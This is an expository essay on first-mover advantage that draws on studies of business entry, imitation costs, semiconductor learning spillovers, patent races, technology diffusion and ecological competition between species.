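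Marvin Lieberman, whose 1988 paper with Montgomery made "first-mover advantage" a standard term, has become more doubtful about it. In 2012 he and Montgomery still judged that advantages in market share were fairly common, though the evidence on profit and survival was mixed. Lieberman now says that "on balance, first-movers don't do well", though he still thinks that being first helps in some circumstances. He considers the problem of failed pioneers missing from the data unsolved. He tried to test whether going first had helped internet companies in the 1990s, but gave up over questions such as whether a firm that entered two days after another should also count as first.

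### Apps for online shops

The rise and fall of firms is easier to follow in digital markets, because outside companies can track the use of each product week by week. *Scale, Concentration, and Entry Timing in the Shopify App Ecosystem* (Assabese, Celis and Destefanis, 2026) examines the apps that merchants add to online shops built on the Shopify platform. Two of the three researchers work for Judge.me, which makes the leading product-review app.

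Later entrants were growing faster than earlier ones in 44 of 50 app categories. In 45 of the 50, the typical app from the earliest quarter of entrants was losing users. Over seven years, the top app changed at least once in 92 percent of 85 categories, and the median category changed leaders three times.

Yet the largest app came from the earliest quarter of entrants in 31 of 54 categories. If entry dates made no difference, the expected number would be 13 or 14. Early entry therefore seems to help an app reach the top, or at least gives it more years to get there, even though most early apps are in decline. Judge.me, an early entrant, grew from about 11,000 installations in 2019 to 531,000 in 2026.

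The growth comparison probably exaggerates the benefit of entering late. An app with a handful of users has almost none to lose, while an established one loses some whenever shops close or switch. The comparison also covers only apps that still had users, and many newcomers disappear quickly. Among tracked apps that vanished, the median one had peaked at eight installations and was gone 68 weeks after launch. Survivorship bias can therefore make late entrants look more successful than they were, as it did for pioneers in the older studies. Assabese and colleagues describe late entry as a riskier strategy that pays off for those who survive.

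Most of these markets also had room for several winners. In 34 of 55 categories the leading app had less than a third of installations, and only 11 categories were highly concentrated. Controlling the platform mattered more than entering early in one of those 11, chat, where Shopify relaunched its own app in 2021, years after its rivals had entered, and held 68 percent of installations by 2025.

### Leading for decades

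Some market leaders last for decades. In 1983, *Advertising Age* looked at the brands that had led 25 product categories in 1923 and found that 19 still led and the other six were still in the top five. People used to cite this as evidence that pioneers endure, but few of these brands had been first. Golder and Tellis could identify the pioneer in 12 of the categories, and of those pioneers only Crisco had become the lasting leader. Even Crisco had slipped to second place in the 1983 ranking, although Golder and Tellis list it as the leader a few years later. Among the leaders that were not first, Hershey entered the chocolate market 61 years after Whitman's, and Kodak began selling cameras 49 years after the daguerreotype.

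Such stability may not be typical either. Golder and Tellis call the 25 categories a select group with unusually steady market shares. Golder later used historical records to challenge the common belief that market shares stay stable, according to Tuck School of Business' *Data Speaks Volumes, If You Know How to Listen*.

A firm can therefore be first, lead early or lead for decades without doing the other two. Trommer's was first in light beer but did not hold the market. Lotus led spreadsheets in the 1980s and lost to Excel. Gillette entered its market 27 years after the pioneer but led it in both 1923 and 1983. In the categories that Golder and Tellis traced, about half of the early leaders were still ahead in 1990, compared with one in nine pioneers.

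## How followers copy, catch up and overtake

A firm that enters late can buy the leader's product, take it apart and see that people want it. How much this helps depends on how much cheaper copying is than inventing, and on how soon the leader's knowledge spreads. But a follower that only copies can at best match the leader. To get ahead, it has to out-invest the leader or move to a better technology, and whether it tries depends on what each firm stands to gain.

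### What it costs to copy a product

The economist Edwin Mansfield, in *Microeconomics of Technological Innovation*, describes the first study to measure the cost of copying. In 1981 he and his colleagues collected data on 48 new products from major firms in the chemical, drug, electronics and machinery industries. They compared what the innovator spent to bring each product to market with what a legal imitation cost, including research, prototypes, equipment, the marketing launch and any work needed to get around a patent. On average the imitator spent about 65 percent as much and took about 70 percent as long. Nobody had yet copied 14 of the products, so the innovators estimated the figures for those.

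Individual products varied widely around these averages. For about half of them, imitation cost either less than 40 percent or more than 90 percent as much as innovation. For about one in seven, copying cost at least as much as inventing, even though the copy was no better than the original. In many of these cases, the innovator had know-how from making related products, which patents do not describe and rivals could not easily get.

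Patents gave less protection than people tend to assume. Rivals imitated 60 percent of the successful patented products within four years. Patents raised the cost of imitation by a median of 11 percent. The increase was about 30 percent for prescription drugs, whose composition rivals could often work out quickly, but only about 7 percent for electronics and machinery. Firms estimated that patents had delayed imitators by less than a few months for about half of the innovations, and by four years or more for about 15 percent. Two products would have been easier to copy if they had been patented, because the application would have disclosed the secret.

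### How soon rivals find out

Imitators can start early because they soon learn what other firms are developing. In a 1985 study of 100 American firms, Mansfield found that rivals generally learned of a firm's decision to develop a new product or process 12 to 18 months after it was made. Details of how the product or process worked generally leaked out within about a year.

Together, the two studies give a rough idea of how long a lead might last. Suppose an innovator needs four years to bring a product to market, so an imitator needs 2.8. A rival that starts work when it hears of the decision, 12 to 18 months in, will launch at about the same time as the innovator. A rival that waits until the details leak out, a year after launch, will be almost four years behind. The calculation combines averages from different samples. The first case is also the most favourable one for the follower,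 because a rival that knows only that a project exists has less to copy and may need longer than 2.8 years.

Some of the leakage is deliberate. An engineer who needs unpublished know-how often cannot find it inside the firm, and the people most likely to have it are counterparts at rival firms. Von Hippel (1988), in *The Sources of Innovation*, points out that this gives engineers a strong reason to ask them.

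Building on a rival's knowledge takes longer than hearing about it. *How Rapidly Does Science Leak Out?* uses citations to measure the delay and finds that the most common lag between firms is 3.3 years for science and 4.8 years for technology.

Rivals also enter new markets much sooner than they used to. Agarwal and Gort (2001), in *First-Mover Advantage and the Speed of Competitive Entry, 1887-1986*, measured how long competitors took to follow 46 major new products into the market. The average fell from almost 33 years around 1900 to 3.4 years for products introduced between 1967 and 1986. Easier copying may be one reason, but larger markets or easier access to money could also explain the faster entry.

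### When experience leaks

A firm's unit costs tend to fall as its total output grows, but this learning curve gives a leader a cost advantage only to the extent that rivals cannot learn from its output too. Irwin and Klenow (1994), in *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry*, estimated how much rivals do learn, using quarterly shipments of seven generations of memory chips by 32 makers from 1974 to 1992. Experience matters a great deal in this industry. A maker may have to throw away 90 percent of its output early in a chip's life, but less than 10 percent later.

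Irwin and Klenow added up each firm's effective experience as follows:

effective experience = own output + α × output of other firms in the same country + γ × output of firms abroad

A firm learned about three times as much from making a chip itself as from a rival's making one. On a scale where 0 means a firm learns nothing from a rival's output and 1 means it learns as much as from its own, the estimates averaged about 0.3 for both domestic and foreign rivals, with no clear difference between them. Each doubling of experience cut costs by about 20 percent, and Japanese firms learned no faster than others.

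At a learning rate of 20 percent, as before, a leader that has made 4,000 units has unit costs 36 percent lower than a follower that has made 1,000, if neither firm learns from the other's production. If each firm instead gains a third of the other's experience, the leader's effective experience is 4,000 + 333 = 4,333 units and the follower's is 1,000 + 1,333 = 2,333. The ratio of the leader's experience to the follower's falls from 4 to about 1.9, and the leader's cost advantage falls to 18 percent.

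| Leader's output relative to the follower's | Cost advantage with no leakage | Cost advantage with one-third leakage |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 20% | 10% |
| 4 times | 36% | 18% |
| 10 times | 52% | 24% |
| 100 times | 77% | 29% |

With this much leakage, the leader's advantage can never exceed 30 percent, because the follower always has at least a third of the leader's experience. Learning from other producers narrows the gap further. If the rest of the industry has made 10,000 units and both firms learn from them at the same rate, the leader's advantage drops from 18 percent to about 9 percent. In practice, the rest of the world had typically produced more than three times as many chips as any single firm.

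The one-third figure is uncertain. Irwin and Klenow had no cost data, so they inferred costs from prices and market shares, using a simple model of competition. Their estimates ranged from 0.13 to 0.47 across the chip generations, and the averages varied from about 0.2 to 0.4 depending on how strongly they assumed demand responds to price.

Newer evidence supports the finding that experience crosses borders, though the estimates depend heavily on the model. The 2026 revision of *Industrial Policy in the Global Semiconductor Sector* (Goldberg, Juhász and colleagues, 2024) puts the learning rate at around 22 percent, with strong spillovers between countries. An earlier version, summarised in NBER's *A Global Perspective on Industrial Policy and the Semiconductor Industry* (2024), put learning within a single firm and technology at only 3.4 percent, but also found substantial learning across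 borders.

Goldberg and colleagues also found no country outside the United States that had built a chip industry without substantial foreign technology, which arrived through foreign investment, joint research and licences. Firms and governments can close these channels. The researchers think such restrictions are why China has struggled to reach the frontier with policies similar to those of other Asian economies, which were US allies and had better access. A leader that can withhold its technology can therefore partly control how fast its lead shrinks.

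### How technologies spread between countries

*An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) covers 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. It finds that countries adopted technologies 45 years after their invention on average, and adopted newer ones faster. *How do new technologies diffuse*, a working paper from the World Intellectual Property Organization, extends the work to 31 technologies, including recent digital and energy ones, and finds an average lag of 41 years.

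Countries differ in how much they use a technology as well as in when it arrives. *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why has Income Diverged?* (Comin and Mestieri, 2013) separates the two. Curves of a technology's use over time have roughly the same shape in different countries, but some lie further to the right and some lie lower. A curve further to the right means that the technology arrived later, and a lower curve means that the country uses it less intensively, even in the long run. The paper's 2022 version measures both differences for 25 major technologies in 139 countries.

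Over the past two centuries, the lag between rich and poor countries in adopting new technologies has shrunk, but the gap in how intensively they use them has widened. This can happen even if the pace of progress does not change. Governments in poorer countries may put up barriers to adoption, or money and workers may flow away from the firms that would use the technology. The WIPO paper finds that developing economies use technologies about 53 percent as intensively as advanced ones.

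According to *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion*, by Comin, Hobijn and Rovito, the differences between countries in the use of a typical technology shrink by about 4 percent a year, and three times as fast for technologies developed since 1925 as for older ones. If we read the 4 percent as λ = −0.04 in the gap equation, the gap halves in about 17 years. This is compatible with the divergence that Comin and Mestieri found, because latecomers can close in on the leaders in each technology while settling further below them in each new one.

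Mansfield found that it generally took more than ten years for all the major American firms in coal, steel, railways and brewing to start using an important new technique. Firms and countries that started late replaced their old methods faster than the early starters had.

These studies measure how much people use a technology, and followers often catch up in use more easily than in the ability to make it. For example, mobile phones can become common in a country that has no factory able to build them.

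### Weapons that are hard to copy

Scholars of international relations have generally assumed that rising powers have an "advantage of backwardness", because they can copy weapons that richer states paid to develop. Gilli and Gilli argue in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* that this no longer holds for the most advanced weapons. They compare the naval rivalry between Britain and Germany before the First World War with China's attempts to match American stealth fighters. Germany built a battleship comparable to the British *Dreadnought* within about three years. A century later, China was still struggling to match American jets, even though it had more ways to spy and far better access to published research.

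Gilli and Gilli attribute this to the complexity of modern fighters, which combine many systems that must all work together. A small flaw in one system can make the whole aircraft useless. In The Diplomat's *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (2019), they note that even a 0.1 percent chance of engine failure is unacceptable in a single-engine fighter. They judged that China lagged in stealth, jet engines and aerospace software, and that engine trouble had also affected its older J-15 fighter.

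Much of the necessary skill is *tacit knowledge*, know-how that people gain by practice and cannot fully write down. Gilli and Gilli, writing for War on the Rocks, quote the former US defense secretary Ashton Carter and his co-authors that "what cannot be written down can hardly be stolen." Stolen blueprints don't help much if the copier lacks the engineers and suppliers to use them. Mansfield likewise found that know-how protected the products that cost at least as much to copy as to invent.

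However, the comparison does not isolate the effect of complexity. Imperial Germany was one of the world's leading industrial powers and China started far behind the United States, so China might have taken longer to copy even a simple weapon. Law and politics also differed. The Diplomat's *From the Dreadnought to Modern Stealth* (2019) objects that export controls and intellectual property law slow the spread of military technology, while the arms trade speeds it up. Some of the delay may therefore be due to American policy rather than the difficulty of the technology. The comparison is good evidence that copying can take decades, but it dates from 2019 and cannot show that the gap will last.

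How much a follower gains from leaked knowledge depends on its own abilities. Mansfield found that firms and countries that spend heavily on research quickly adopt innovations made by others. Their research lets them understand and improve on a rival's work, so copying the 48 products he studied was cheap partly because the imitators had already spent money on research.

### Whether the leader or the challenger tries harder

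Copying narrows a gap but does not reverse it. Who makes the next advance depends partly on who would gain more from it. Economists call the firm that already holds a market the *incumbent*.

In 1982 Richard Gilbert and David Newbery argued that an incumbent gains more from a new patent than an entrant does. Suppose a monopolist earns 100 a year, but a rival with a patent on a substitute could enter the market, leaving each firm with 40. Their combined profit would be lower than the monopolist's because competition lowers prices. The patent is worth 40 a year to the entrant and 60 to the incumbent, which would earn 100 with it and 40 without it. If the patent goes to the highest spender, the incumbent will outspend the entrant, even if it never uses the invention. Buying a patent to keep a rival out is called *pre-emption*. In general, the incumbent gains more whenever monopoly profit m is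 larger than the two firms' combined profit 2d, where d is each firm's profit after entry.

Pre-emption becomes expensive if there is more than one way into the market. If either of two patents would let a rival in, the incumbent would have to outbid an offer of 40 a year for each, spending at least 80 a year to protect 60. Rivals found a way around most of the patents in Mansfield's sample within four years, so a single patent rarely keeps them out of a market for long.

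Salant (1982), in *Comment on Gilbert and Newbery's "Preemptive patenting and the persistence of monopoly"*, pointed out that the argument also assumes nobody can sell a patent. If firms can sell patents, an entrant that is better at research wins the race and can then sell its patent to the incumbent for between 40 and 60. The incumbent may then keep its monopoly, but with an invention made by the entrant.

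*Uncertain Innovation and the Persistence of Monopoly* (Reinganum, 1984) models a race to innovate in which no amount of spending guarantees success. In the model, the incumbent invests less than a challenger and wins less than half the time. A monopolist that isn't sure a rival will succeed has less reason to hurry, because a successful invention would replace profits it is already making, while the challenger has no such profits to lose.

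A simplified example combines the two arguments. In the modest case, the new product is the substitute described above, which adds nothing to a monopolist's profit. In the radical case, the new product earns its owner 150 and makes the old one worthless. The table shows what each firm gains by making the discovery itself.

| Chance that the entrant succeeds if the incumbent does not | Modest: incumbent gains | Modest: entrant gains | Radical: incumbent gains | Radical: entrant gains |
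|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 60 | 40 | 150 | 150 |
| 50% | 30 | 40 | 100 | 150 |
| 0% | 0 | 40 | 50 | 150 |

The top row is Gilbert and Newbery's case. The incumbent knows that it will lose its monopoly unless it acts, so it gains more than the entrant from a modest invention and just as much from a radical one. In the second row, the incumbent has an even chance of keeping its old profit of 100 if it does nothing. A radical invention then adds 150 to its profit half of the time and only 50 the other half, when its profit rises from 100 to 150. With these numbers, the incumbent has the stronger incentive only if the invention is modest and the entrant's chance of success is above two-thirds.

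An incumbent is most likely to stay ahead when improvements are small, research spending reliably produces results and a rival is clearly close behind. A challenger has the advantage when the invention would wipe out the old product and nobody can tell who will find it or when. These conditions affect each firm's incentive to invest, but an incumbent with the weaker incentive may still win because it has more money or better researchers. A firm can also choose to replace its own profitable product, as Gillette did with its razors.

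Most of these models stop after a single invention. Reinganum's *Innovation and Industry Evolution* extended the analysis to a series of inventions, in which each winner becomes the next incumbent. A firm keeps its monopoly only until a challenger makes the next discovery, so the leader keeps changing. *Competition and Sequential Research and Development* (2025) notes that later research no longer gives a single answer on whether competition speeds up or slows down innovation. The effect depends on the intensity of rivalry, the type of technology and how the research proceeds.

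### When the follower gives up

Research often takes several steps, and competitors can see each other's progress. In the mid-1980s Christopher Harris and John Vickers found that a lead in such a race can discourage a rival. In the simplest version, two firms advance at the same speed and each step always succeeds. A firm that is one step behind knows it will lose, so it stops spending. The leader can then slow down because it no longer has a competitor.

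Uncertainty gives the follower a reason to continue, but only if trying is cheap enough. Suppose two firms are competing for a patent worth 100. In each round a firm can pay 10 for a 50 percent chance of completing its next step, and if both finish in the same round they toss a coin for the patent. If both firms need one more step, each wins half the time and pays about 13 on average, for an expected profit of 37. If the leader needs one step and the follower needs two, a follower that keeps going wins one time in six. Its expected prize is 16.7, but it pays 17.8 on average, so it does better to quit. If each round cost 5, it would pay 8.9 on average and would stay in the race.

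Harris and Vickers found that the leader generally invests more than the follower in such uncertain races, and that both invest most when they are close together. Once one firm has a clear lead, investment can therefore fall long before anyone has won. This route to lasting dominance differs from pre-emption because the leader's position alone is enough to make its rivals drop out.

The result depends on a prize that only one firm can win. A firm that comes second in a patent race may get nothing, but a late entrant in an ordinary market can still make money by selling a copy, as most of Mansfield's imitators presumably hoped to. The result also depends on followers knowing that they are behind, because they will keep spending if they think they are level.

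### Leapfrogging

A follower can also overtake the leader without first catching up, by moving to a newer technology in which the leader's experience is of little use. This is called *leapfrogging*. In the example above, suppose the follower that needs two steps could instead try a different method that would finish in one step, with a 25 percent chance of success per round at the same price of 10. It would win 30 percent of the time, for an expected prize of 30, and pay 16 on average. It would therefore gain 14 on average by staying in the race instead of giving up.

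Irwin and Klenow found only two of seven cases in which experience with one generation of memory chips gave a meaningful cost advantage in the next. Between the 16K and 64K generations, named for the number of bits a chip could store, seven new firms entered the market and five left. In the following generation, four entered and three left.

A leader does not have to start from nothing with each new generation. A company such as Samsung can still have more money than its rivals after its lead in know-how has gone. Goldberg and colleagues also find that learning now carries over between technologies within the same factory, which should make leapfrogging harder than it was in the 1970s and 1980s. *Learning by Doing and Multiproduction Effects Over the Life Cycle*, another study of memory chips, finds that learning is strongest at the beginning of a product's life, so a newcomer that enters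 at the start of a new generation gains the most valuable experience at the same time as everyone else.

According to von Hippel, minimills displaced large integrated steel producers in many products. Minimills melt scrap in electric furnaces, while integrated producers first make iron from ore. As a result, much of the older firms' investment in blast furnaces did not help them compete with minimills.

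Large firms often respond slowly to disruptive technologies, and this need not be a mistake. In *Strategic Experimentation and Disruptive Technological Change*, Schivardi and Schneider model firms that can improve both an old and a new technology while still learning how good the new one can become. An incumbent may then have good reasons to keep improving the old one. The model also accounts for the historical observation that market leadership often changes hands when a new technology spreads slowly.

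The same uncertainty can give a newcomer reason to wait. Chen, Ishida and Mukherjee (2022), in *Pioneer, Early Follower or Late Entrant*, model firms that want to enter a market before their rivals but can also learn from watching others enter. In their model, moving first is an advantage early on, but later it is better to move second.

A country can leapfrog a stage of technology without overtaking the leaders. Many people in poorer countries got a mobile phone without ever having had a landline, and their countries avoided the cost of laying copper wire to every house. But these countries bought much of the equipment from firms in richer countries, which remained ahead in making it.

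## Competition in evolution: one survivor or many

Biologists can rerun some contests between living things from the beginning, which nobody can do with a market. In *The Struggle for Existence* (1934), the Russian biologist Gause described contests between species of *Paramecium*, single-celled creatures that live in water and eat bacteria. He kept them in test tubes, and each day he gave them fresh food and removed a tenth of the population, so there was always some room to grow.

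On its own, *Paramecium aurelia* grew to a total volume of 105 units and *Paramecium caudatum* to 64. When Gause put them in the same tube, both multiplied for about five days, until they were eating all the food. By then *P. aurelia* had a volume of about 65 and *P. caudatum* about 25. Each day Gause removed some of the organisms, and *P. aurelia* grew back faster and took some of its rival's food, until *P. caudatum* died out. In every contest between these two species, one completely displaced the other.

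*P. aurelia* had no head start over *P. caudatum* in the tube. It won because it suited the conditions better, and in other conditions its advantage was less clear. Gause, Nastukova and Alpatov (1934), in *The influence of biologically conditioned media*, ran a version in which *P. caudatum* multiplied faster but *P. aurelia* withstood waste products better. The outcome also depended on which species were competing. According to Macmillan's textbook figure *Competitive Exclusion or Coexistence?*, *P. caudatum* survived alongside a third species, *P. bursaria*, which occupied a different niche, eating mainly yeast cells while *P. caudatum* ate mainly floating bacteria.

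Hardin (1960), in *The Competitive Exclusion Principle*, summarised the idea as "Complete competitors cannot coexist." He illustrated it with a bank that pays one depositor 2 percent interest and another 2.01 percent. Whenever their combined savings reach two million dollars, the bank halves both accounts. The depositor with the better rate eventually has everything, but this can take a long time. If they start with equal deposits and the bank pays interest once a year, the favoured depositor needs about 23,500 years to become ten times as rich as the other.

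If a bank pays one depositor a higher interest rate, and rates don't depend on balances, that depositor will eventually have the most money even after starting far behind. Exclusion similarly favours the better competitor. Increasing returns can also leave a single winner, but they favour whoever is ahead.

Hardin admitted that no single experiment could refute the competitive exclusion principle. If two similar species keep living together, a believer can always say they differ in some way nobody has noticed. The ecologist LaMont Cole replied in *Competitive Exclusion* (1960) that the principle as usually stated had little justification, and that a trite maxim could lead people to neglect important evidence. Cole's warning is fair, but the principle is still useful because it prompts researchers to look for whatever keeps the weaker competitor alive.

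### The competition equations

Gause tested equations that the mathematicians Vito Volterra and Alfred Lotka had worked out. Each species has a *carrying capacity* K, the number of individuals that the habitat can support when the species has it to itself. The equations for two species are:

dN₁/dt = r₁N₁ × (K₁ − N₁ − aN₂) / K₁

dN₂/dt = r₂N₂ × (K₂ − N₂ − bN₁) / K₂

N is the number of individuals and r is the rate at which the species grows when it has unlimited room. The bracket is the room left. The *competition coefficient* a is the number of species 1's places that one individual of species 2 takes up, and b is the number of species 2's places that one individual of species 1 takes up. A coefficient of 0 means that a rival takes up no room, and a coefficient of 1 means that it takes up as much room as another member of the same species.

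Coefficients can be well above 1. Gause grew two kinds of yeast together, both of which stop growing when alcohol builds up. Volume for volume, *Schizosaccharomyces* held back *Saccharomyces* about three times as much as *Saccharomyces* held back itself, mainly because *Schizosaccharomyces* made about twice as much alcohol. When Gause let in some air, the coefficient fell from about 3 to 1.25. A coefficient therefore depends on the environment as well as on the two competitors.

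Which species survive depends on whether a few individuals of one can multiply in a habitat the other has already filled. The newcomers can multiply only if their own carrying capacity is larger than the number of places the residents take up. The table shows the results for a species 1 with a carrying capacity of 1,000 and a species 2 with a carrying capacity of 800.

| a (effect of 2 on 1) | b (effect of 1 on 2) | Room for species 1 if species 2 is established | Room for species 2 if species 1 is established | Outcome |
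|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 1,000 − 480 = 520 | 800 − 500 = 300 | both persist |
| 0.6 | 1.0 | 1,000 − 480 = 520 | 800 − 1,000 = −200 | species 1 always wins |
| 1.4 | 1.4 | 1,000 − 1,120 = −120 | 800 − 1,400 = −600 | whichever is established first wins |

When both species persist, their numbers settle where neither has room to grow, so N₁ + 0.6N₂ = 1,000 and N₂ + 0.5N₁ = 800. This gives about 743 of species 1 and 429 of species 2. They reach these numbers whichever came first and however long the other took to arrive, so a head start has no lasting effect on their numbers. When species 1 always wins, a head start for species 2 only delays species 2's extinction.

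Only the last row has a true first-mover advantage. There, each individual harms the other species more than its own, so whichever species is already common keeps the other out. A latecomer can still win if it arrives in large enough numbers. With equal growth rates, species 2 wins only if it starts out more than five times as numerous as species 1. Once species 2 has filled the habitat with 800 individuals, species 1 can displace it by arriving with more than 160. Species 2 would need more than 5,000 individuals to displace an established population of 1,000.

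In the first two rows, the growth rates r don't affect which species wins. A species that multiplies quickly can be far ahead early on and still lose, or end up with the smaller share.

### When arriving first decides the winner

A *priority effect* occurs when the order in which species arrive changes how they affect one another (Stroud, Delory and colleagues, 2024, *Priority effects transcend scales and disciplines in biology*). Some ecologists use the term only for the outcome in the table's last row, where neither species can invade the other.

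Grainger, Letten and colleagues (2019), in *Applying modern coexistence theory to priority effects*, looked for that strict kind among four types of yeast that live in flower nectar. They let one yeast establish itself, added a small number of another, and measured whether the newcomer could grow. They tested each pair both ways, in artificial nectars with different amounts of sugar and acid.

In 13 of the 32 combinations analysed, neither yeast could invade the other. In the other 19, only one could invade the other. The yeasts had a strict ranking. A weaker yeast never invaded a stronger one, but an established weaker yeast could sometimes keep a stronger one out. Fewer than half of the 32 results were statistically clear-cut, so the exact proportions are uncertain.

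In more than 90 percent of the combinations, the competitors harmed each other more than they harmed their own kind, which is the basic condition for a priority effect. Most of these combinations still did not produce one, because one yeast was too much better than the other. Priority effects were more common in sugary nectar, where the yeasts were more evenly matched. So being first decides the outcome only if the rivals are close in quality.

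Competition between flour beetle species can be hard to predict. The ecologist Thomas Park spent more than a decade putting two species together in closed containers. One always eliminated the other, but under some conditions the winner varied, however carefully he controlled the experiment. *Consequences of phenological shifts are determined by the number of generations* reports a more recent experiment with the same two species that varied their order of arrival. In general, the earlier a species arrived, the larger its final population, and *Tribolium castaneum* could exclude its rival if it arrived early.

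A head start can also change which abilities help a species compete. In a plant experiment, *Priority effects can be explained by competitive traits*, the strongest competitors were a mixture of grasses, legumes and other herbs when all the species started together. When some species had a head start, the strongest competitors were all legumes, and early arrivals sometimes outcompeted latecomers almost completely.

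Often the first arrival gains only a larger share. In the gut bacterium *Bacteroides vulgatus*, different strains can live together, probably because they use different foods. *Experimental evaluation of ecological principles* found that a strain still reached higher numbers if it arrived first, and that arriving early could make up for being a weaker competitor. In another gut bacterium, *Akkermansia muciniphila*, which lives only in the mucus layer, strains excluded each other because this narrower niche had room for only one.

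These experiments involve small organisms over short periods, and residents that stay longer can also evolve. *Character displacement or priority effects* presents a mathematical model in which the two species coexist if the newcomer arrives at one stage of the resident's evolution, but the newcomer dies out if it arrives at another. A time lead can therefore matter because of how the leader evolves during it.

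### One ancestor for all life

Every known organism uses nearly the same genetic code, the set of rules by which cells translate genes into proteins. Together with other shared features, this is strong evidence that all known life has a common ancestor. In terms of ancestry, life on Earth looks like an extreme winner-takes-all outcome.

In *The First World Takeover* (2008), the AI theorist Yudkowsky argues that the first replicator, a molecule or set of molecules that could copy itself, took over the world. In his account, it won because it made copying errors, and some of the errors produced better replicators. This amounted to a search for improvements when nothing else on the planet was searching. He has used this history as a precedent in arguments about self-improving AI.

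He also remarks that few copies of the first replicator are still around, and that evolution was what really took over. Many biologists think that life relied on RNA, a chemical relative of DNA, before DNA became its main store of information. On a more speculative theory, the earliest replicators were mineral crystals, which organic molecules later replaced. Either way, evolution long outlasted the design that started it, much as spreadsheets outlasted VisiCalc.

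A common ancestor is also weaker evidence of a takeover than it seems, because a single line can end up as everyone's ancestor by luck. Suppose a pool always holds 1,000 cells that all reproduce equally well. Lines still die out by chance, and after about 2,000 generations, on average, every cell descends from just one of the original 1,000.

Luck cannot explain the outcome for life as a whole unless it happened very early. The process takes about twice as many generations as there are individuals in the population, so with the roughly 10³⁰ microbes now on Earth, it would take far longer than the age of the universe. But life may have passed through a small population early on, in which case luck and selection could both have played a part.

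Nobody knows whether the first replicator had rivals. Yudkowsky suspects that life began only once, because he thinks the stars would already teem with life if replicators formed easily. The first replicator would then have been a first mover with no competitors. If life did start more than once, established organisms could have kept newcomers out by eating them. Charles Darwin pointed out in an 1871 letter that living creatures would now eat any new life-like chemistry before it could develop.

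In the same year as his essay, Yudkowsky debated these questions with the economist Robin Hanson, in an exchange later published as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky 2013). Hanson agreed that our form of life seems to have eliminated all trace of any other. Yudkowsky listed reproduction among the things that make an outcome less unequal, because a successful competitor may divide and differentiate. This happened with life on Earth, where one lineage won but its descendants became millions of species that coexist and compete with one another.

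### The replacement of other humans

*Homo sapiens* is the only human species alive today, but for most of human history several lived at once. *Homo erectus* had spread from Africa into Asia by nearly two million years ago, and Neanderthals lived in Europe and western Asia for several hundred thousand years. *Homo sapiens* arose in Africa about 300,000 years ago and settled in Europe in large numbers about 45,000 years ago. By about 40,000 years ago, the Neanderthals had disappeared.

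The replacement of Neanderthals by *Homo sapiens* was a victory for latecomers, though people sometimes treat it as the model of a decisive lead. The Neanderthals were already established and adapted to the local climate. Earlier groups of *Homo sapiens* had reached the Middle East more than 100,000 years ago but did not spread permanently across Europe and Asia. Hanson wrote in *History of Transition Inequality* (2008) that later waves of people leaving Africa seem to have almost completely displaced the earlier ones.

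Two years later, researchers published a draft of the Neanderthal genome, which showed that the two species had interbred. People whose ancestors lived outside Africa inherited about 2 percent of their DNA from Neanderthals. Some populations, especially in New Guinea and Australia, also have DNA from the Denisovans, another extinct group from Asia. Many Tibetans carry a Denisovan gene variant that helps them live at high altitude.

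*Homo sapiens* replaced the other species as separate populations but also absorbed some of their genes, including useful ones. The reason for the replacement is still disputed, but better tools, larger social networks, disease and climate may all have contributed. The Neanderthals disappeared despite a head start of several hundred thousand years. They were few in number, which made them vulnerable to bad luck and to gradual absorption by a larger population.

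### Why so many species survive

A small sample of lake water can contain dozens of species of phytoplankton, the microscopic algae and bacteria that live on sunlight. Ecologists call this the *paradox of the plankton*, because these species all float in the same water and need much the same things, such as light, nitrogen and phosphorus. In summer, nitrogen and phosphorus are so scarce that competition should be severe. If the best competitor always eliminated the others, only a few species should remain.

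One explanation for coexistence is that conditions change before any species can displace the others. Suppose one species grows faster than another by one percent a day. Over a 90-day summer it gains about 2.5-fold on its rival, a large lead, but the rival is still common. When the water cools, a different species may have the advantage. If the summer never ended, the lead would grow to about 38-fold in a year and 1,400-fold in two.

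Two species can also coexist if nitrogen limits the growth of one and phosphorus limits the growth of the other. Some species survive bad periods as seeds or dormant cells and multiply again when conditions suit them. Animals that eat whichever species is most common can prevent any one species from taking over.

Several competitors can also coexist when none of them beats all the others. Some strains of the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* make a toxin called colicin, which kills sensitive strains. Resistant strains survive the toxin, but their resistance makes them grow more slowly than sensitive strains. Making the toxin slows growth even more, so resistant strains outgrow the toxin makers. Toxin makers therefore beat sensitive strains, sensitive strains beat resistant ones, and resistant strains beat toxin makers, as in rock-paper-scissors.

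In 2002, biologists published an experiment that put all three strains together. On a solid surface, where each colony competed only with its neighbours, all three survived for the whole experiment of about 66 generations. In a shaken flask, only the resistant strain remained, because the toxin makers had killed off the sensitive strain, the only one that could outcompete it. When the researchers grew the bacteria on plates but mixed the colonies at each daily transfer, the result was much the same as in the flask.

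So the circle of strengths and weaknesses preserved the three strains only when competition was also local. The experiment ended after a week because new resistant mutants were beginning to change the contest, so it cannot show whether the balance would have lasted longer. *Spatial structure*, a review of microbial communities, reaches the same conclusion about structured environments from a wider set of studies. According to *Nutrients and flow shape the cyclic dominance games between Escherichia coli strains*, such circles are widespread among microbes and more common in plants than in animals, where they seem rare.

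A species can also survive by reaching new places before its rivals, even if it does not hold them for long. *Ecological succession and the competition-colonization trade-off in microbial communities* found that in patchy habitats, *E. coli* reached new patches quickly while *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* was the stronger competitor. They coexisted because *E. coli* could keep finding patches its rival had not yet reached.

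Competitive exclusion can be hard to detect in nature. *Guild Structure in Coral Reef Fishes* tested whether reef fishes live together in the pattern that competitive exclusion predicts, and did not find that pattern. The fishes may still compete, because they may differ in ways that a list of where each species lives doesn't show.

### Twelve flasks of bacteria

In 1988 the American biologist Richard Lenski started twelve populations of *E. coli* from a single strain. Every day, someone moves one percent of each population into a flask of fresh liquid, where the bacteria multiply a hundredfold, over between six and seven generations, until they run out of glucose, the only food Lenski expected them to use. The flasks are shaken, so they contain no separate habitats.

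At first, better mutants repeatedly replaced their predecessors, as one would expect in a setting that seems ideal for a single winner. But Benjamin Good and colleagues (2017) sequenced DNA from samples taken every 500 generations, up to generation 60,000, and found that most of the twelve populations had split into lineages that coexisted for long periods while each continued to evolve.

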